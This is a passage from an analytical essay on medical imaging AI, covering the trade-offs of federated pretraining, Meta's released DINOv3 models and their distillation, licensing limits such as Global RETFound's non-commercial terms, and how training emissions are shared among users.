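Federated pretraining also requires local hardware, because every hospital has to train the full network on its own GPUs. A hospital with one slow card either holds up the others or contributes less. The weights can also reveal something about the patients, as they can in Global RETFound. In a secure environment with UK LLC's rules, the method could not work, because a model would have to enter and leave in every round.

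### One large run for everyone

Meta argues for a different arrangement, in which one company pays for a very large training run and everyone else uses the result. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* presents a family of released models that users can adapt with a few labelled images. Few users could run the largest model comfortably, so the argument depends on how well Meta can shrink it.

Siméoni and colleagues made the smaller models by distillation. They trained several at once, so the original model had to process each image only once. The largest distilled vision transformer has 840 million parameters, an eighth as many as the original, and comes close to it on general image tests. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 1.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 13.4 for the original, and fits easily on a gaming graphics card.

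On this evidence, a hospital loses little by using a model small enough to run on its own equipment, and it gets some of the benefit of a project it could never have paid for. The tests don't show how much the smaller model loses on medical images. When Microsoft distilled Prov-GigaPath, accuracy fell most on the hardest task, and even the original DINOv3 did poorly on tissue slides.

Some medical users need the training method more than the weights. Meta's page mentions Orakl Oncology, a cancer research company, and the French engineering school CentraleSupélec, which pretrained a DINO model on images of organoids, small clumps of tissue grown in a laboratory. Because these images are so unlike everyday photographs, the published training method may have been Meta's most useful contribution, but the users still had to pay for their own pretraining.

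Relying on released models gives the companies that make them considerable control, and medical groups already depend heavily on the DINOv2 weights. Meta chose to train DINOv3 on Instagram posts, and a hospital that finds a weakness in the model can adapt it but can't ask for a version trained on other data. Meta could also stop releasing its best models. Medical research could continue with existing copies of DINOv2 and DINOv3, but it would gradually fall behind the models Meta kept private.

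A licence can restrict how people use a model that anyone can download. Global RETFound's developers plan to use a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A university could fine-tune the model and publish its findings, but a start-up would need separate permission to sell a screening service based on it. Hospitals that charge their patients could not be sure whether the licence allowed them to use it. This restriction may matter most in countries where a small local company is more likely than a university to bring screening to clinics. It is also odd for a project meant to widen access, though it may reassure hospitals that don't want a company to profit from their patients' photographs.

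Uncertainty about a licence can have the same effect as a ban. Jun avoided Meta's code when developing OpenPath because Jun believed DINOv3's licence was non-commercial. Meta had announced DINOv3 under what it called a commercial licence, though one with conditions. A hospital's lawyers might be just as cautious.

Developers who have permission to use a model commercially still need approval to use it on patients. Regulators assess a finished product for a stated purpose, so anyone who builds a diagnostic system on DINOv3 has to test it and show that it works. If Meta later releases a better model, switching to it may mean repeating some of the tests.

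### Sharing out the carbon

Releasing a model spreads the environmental cost of its development over everyone who uses it:

emissions per user = project total ÷ number of users + emissions from the user's own adaptation

If 1,000 groups use DINOv3, each group's share of the project's 2,600 tonnes of emissions is 2.6 tonnes, and if 10,000 use it, the share is 260 kg. Light adaptation adds almost nothing. Fine-tuning RETFound for 1.2 hours on a T4 rated at 70 watts emits about 36 grams by the standard formula.

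Whether sharing saves carbon depends on what users would have done otherwise. The table shows how many users would have to skip a training run of their own for the savings to equal the DINOv3 project's emissions.

| Run that each user avoids | Emissions per run | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 0.46 tonnes | about 5,700 |
| Midnight-12k | 3.2 tonnes | about 810 |
| DINOv3's final run | 18 tonnes | about 140 |

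Download counts aren't enough to work out the emissions avoided by releasing DINOv3, because many people who download it would never have trained a model. For them, the release makes valuable new research possible but doesn't reduce emissions. A group that continues pretraining the downloaded weights on its own images doesn't avoid much either. About 5,700 continued pretraining runs of RETFound's size would emit as much as the whole DINOv3 project.

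Duplicated projects can cancel the emissions saved by sharing a model. Suppose 10,000 groups each avoid a run like RETFound's, saving 4,600 tonnes in total. If one shared project emits 2,600 tonnes, the net saving is 2,000 tonnes. If a second company emits another 2,600 tonnes training a similar model for the same users, the total is 600 tonnes higher than if every group had trained its own. The second company's emissions depend heavily on where it trains. On LUMI, generating the electricity for the same work would emit about 27 tonnes, based on the published figure for river hydropower.

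Some duplication is worth its emissions. Sophont's repeat of Midnight usefully checked the original result, and a second source of general models would make hospitals less dependent on Meta. Developers waste the most when they repeat each other's failures. The final run was a tiny part of the DINOv3 project, so a team building a rival model could save far more from a record of failed trials than from a faster final run.
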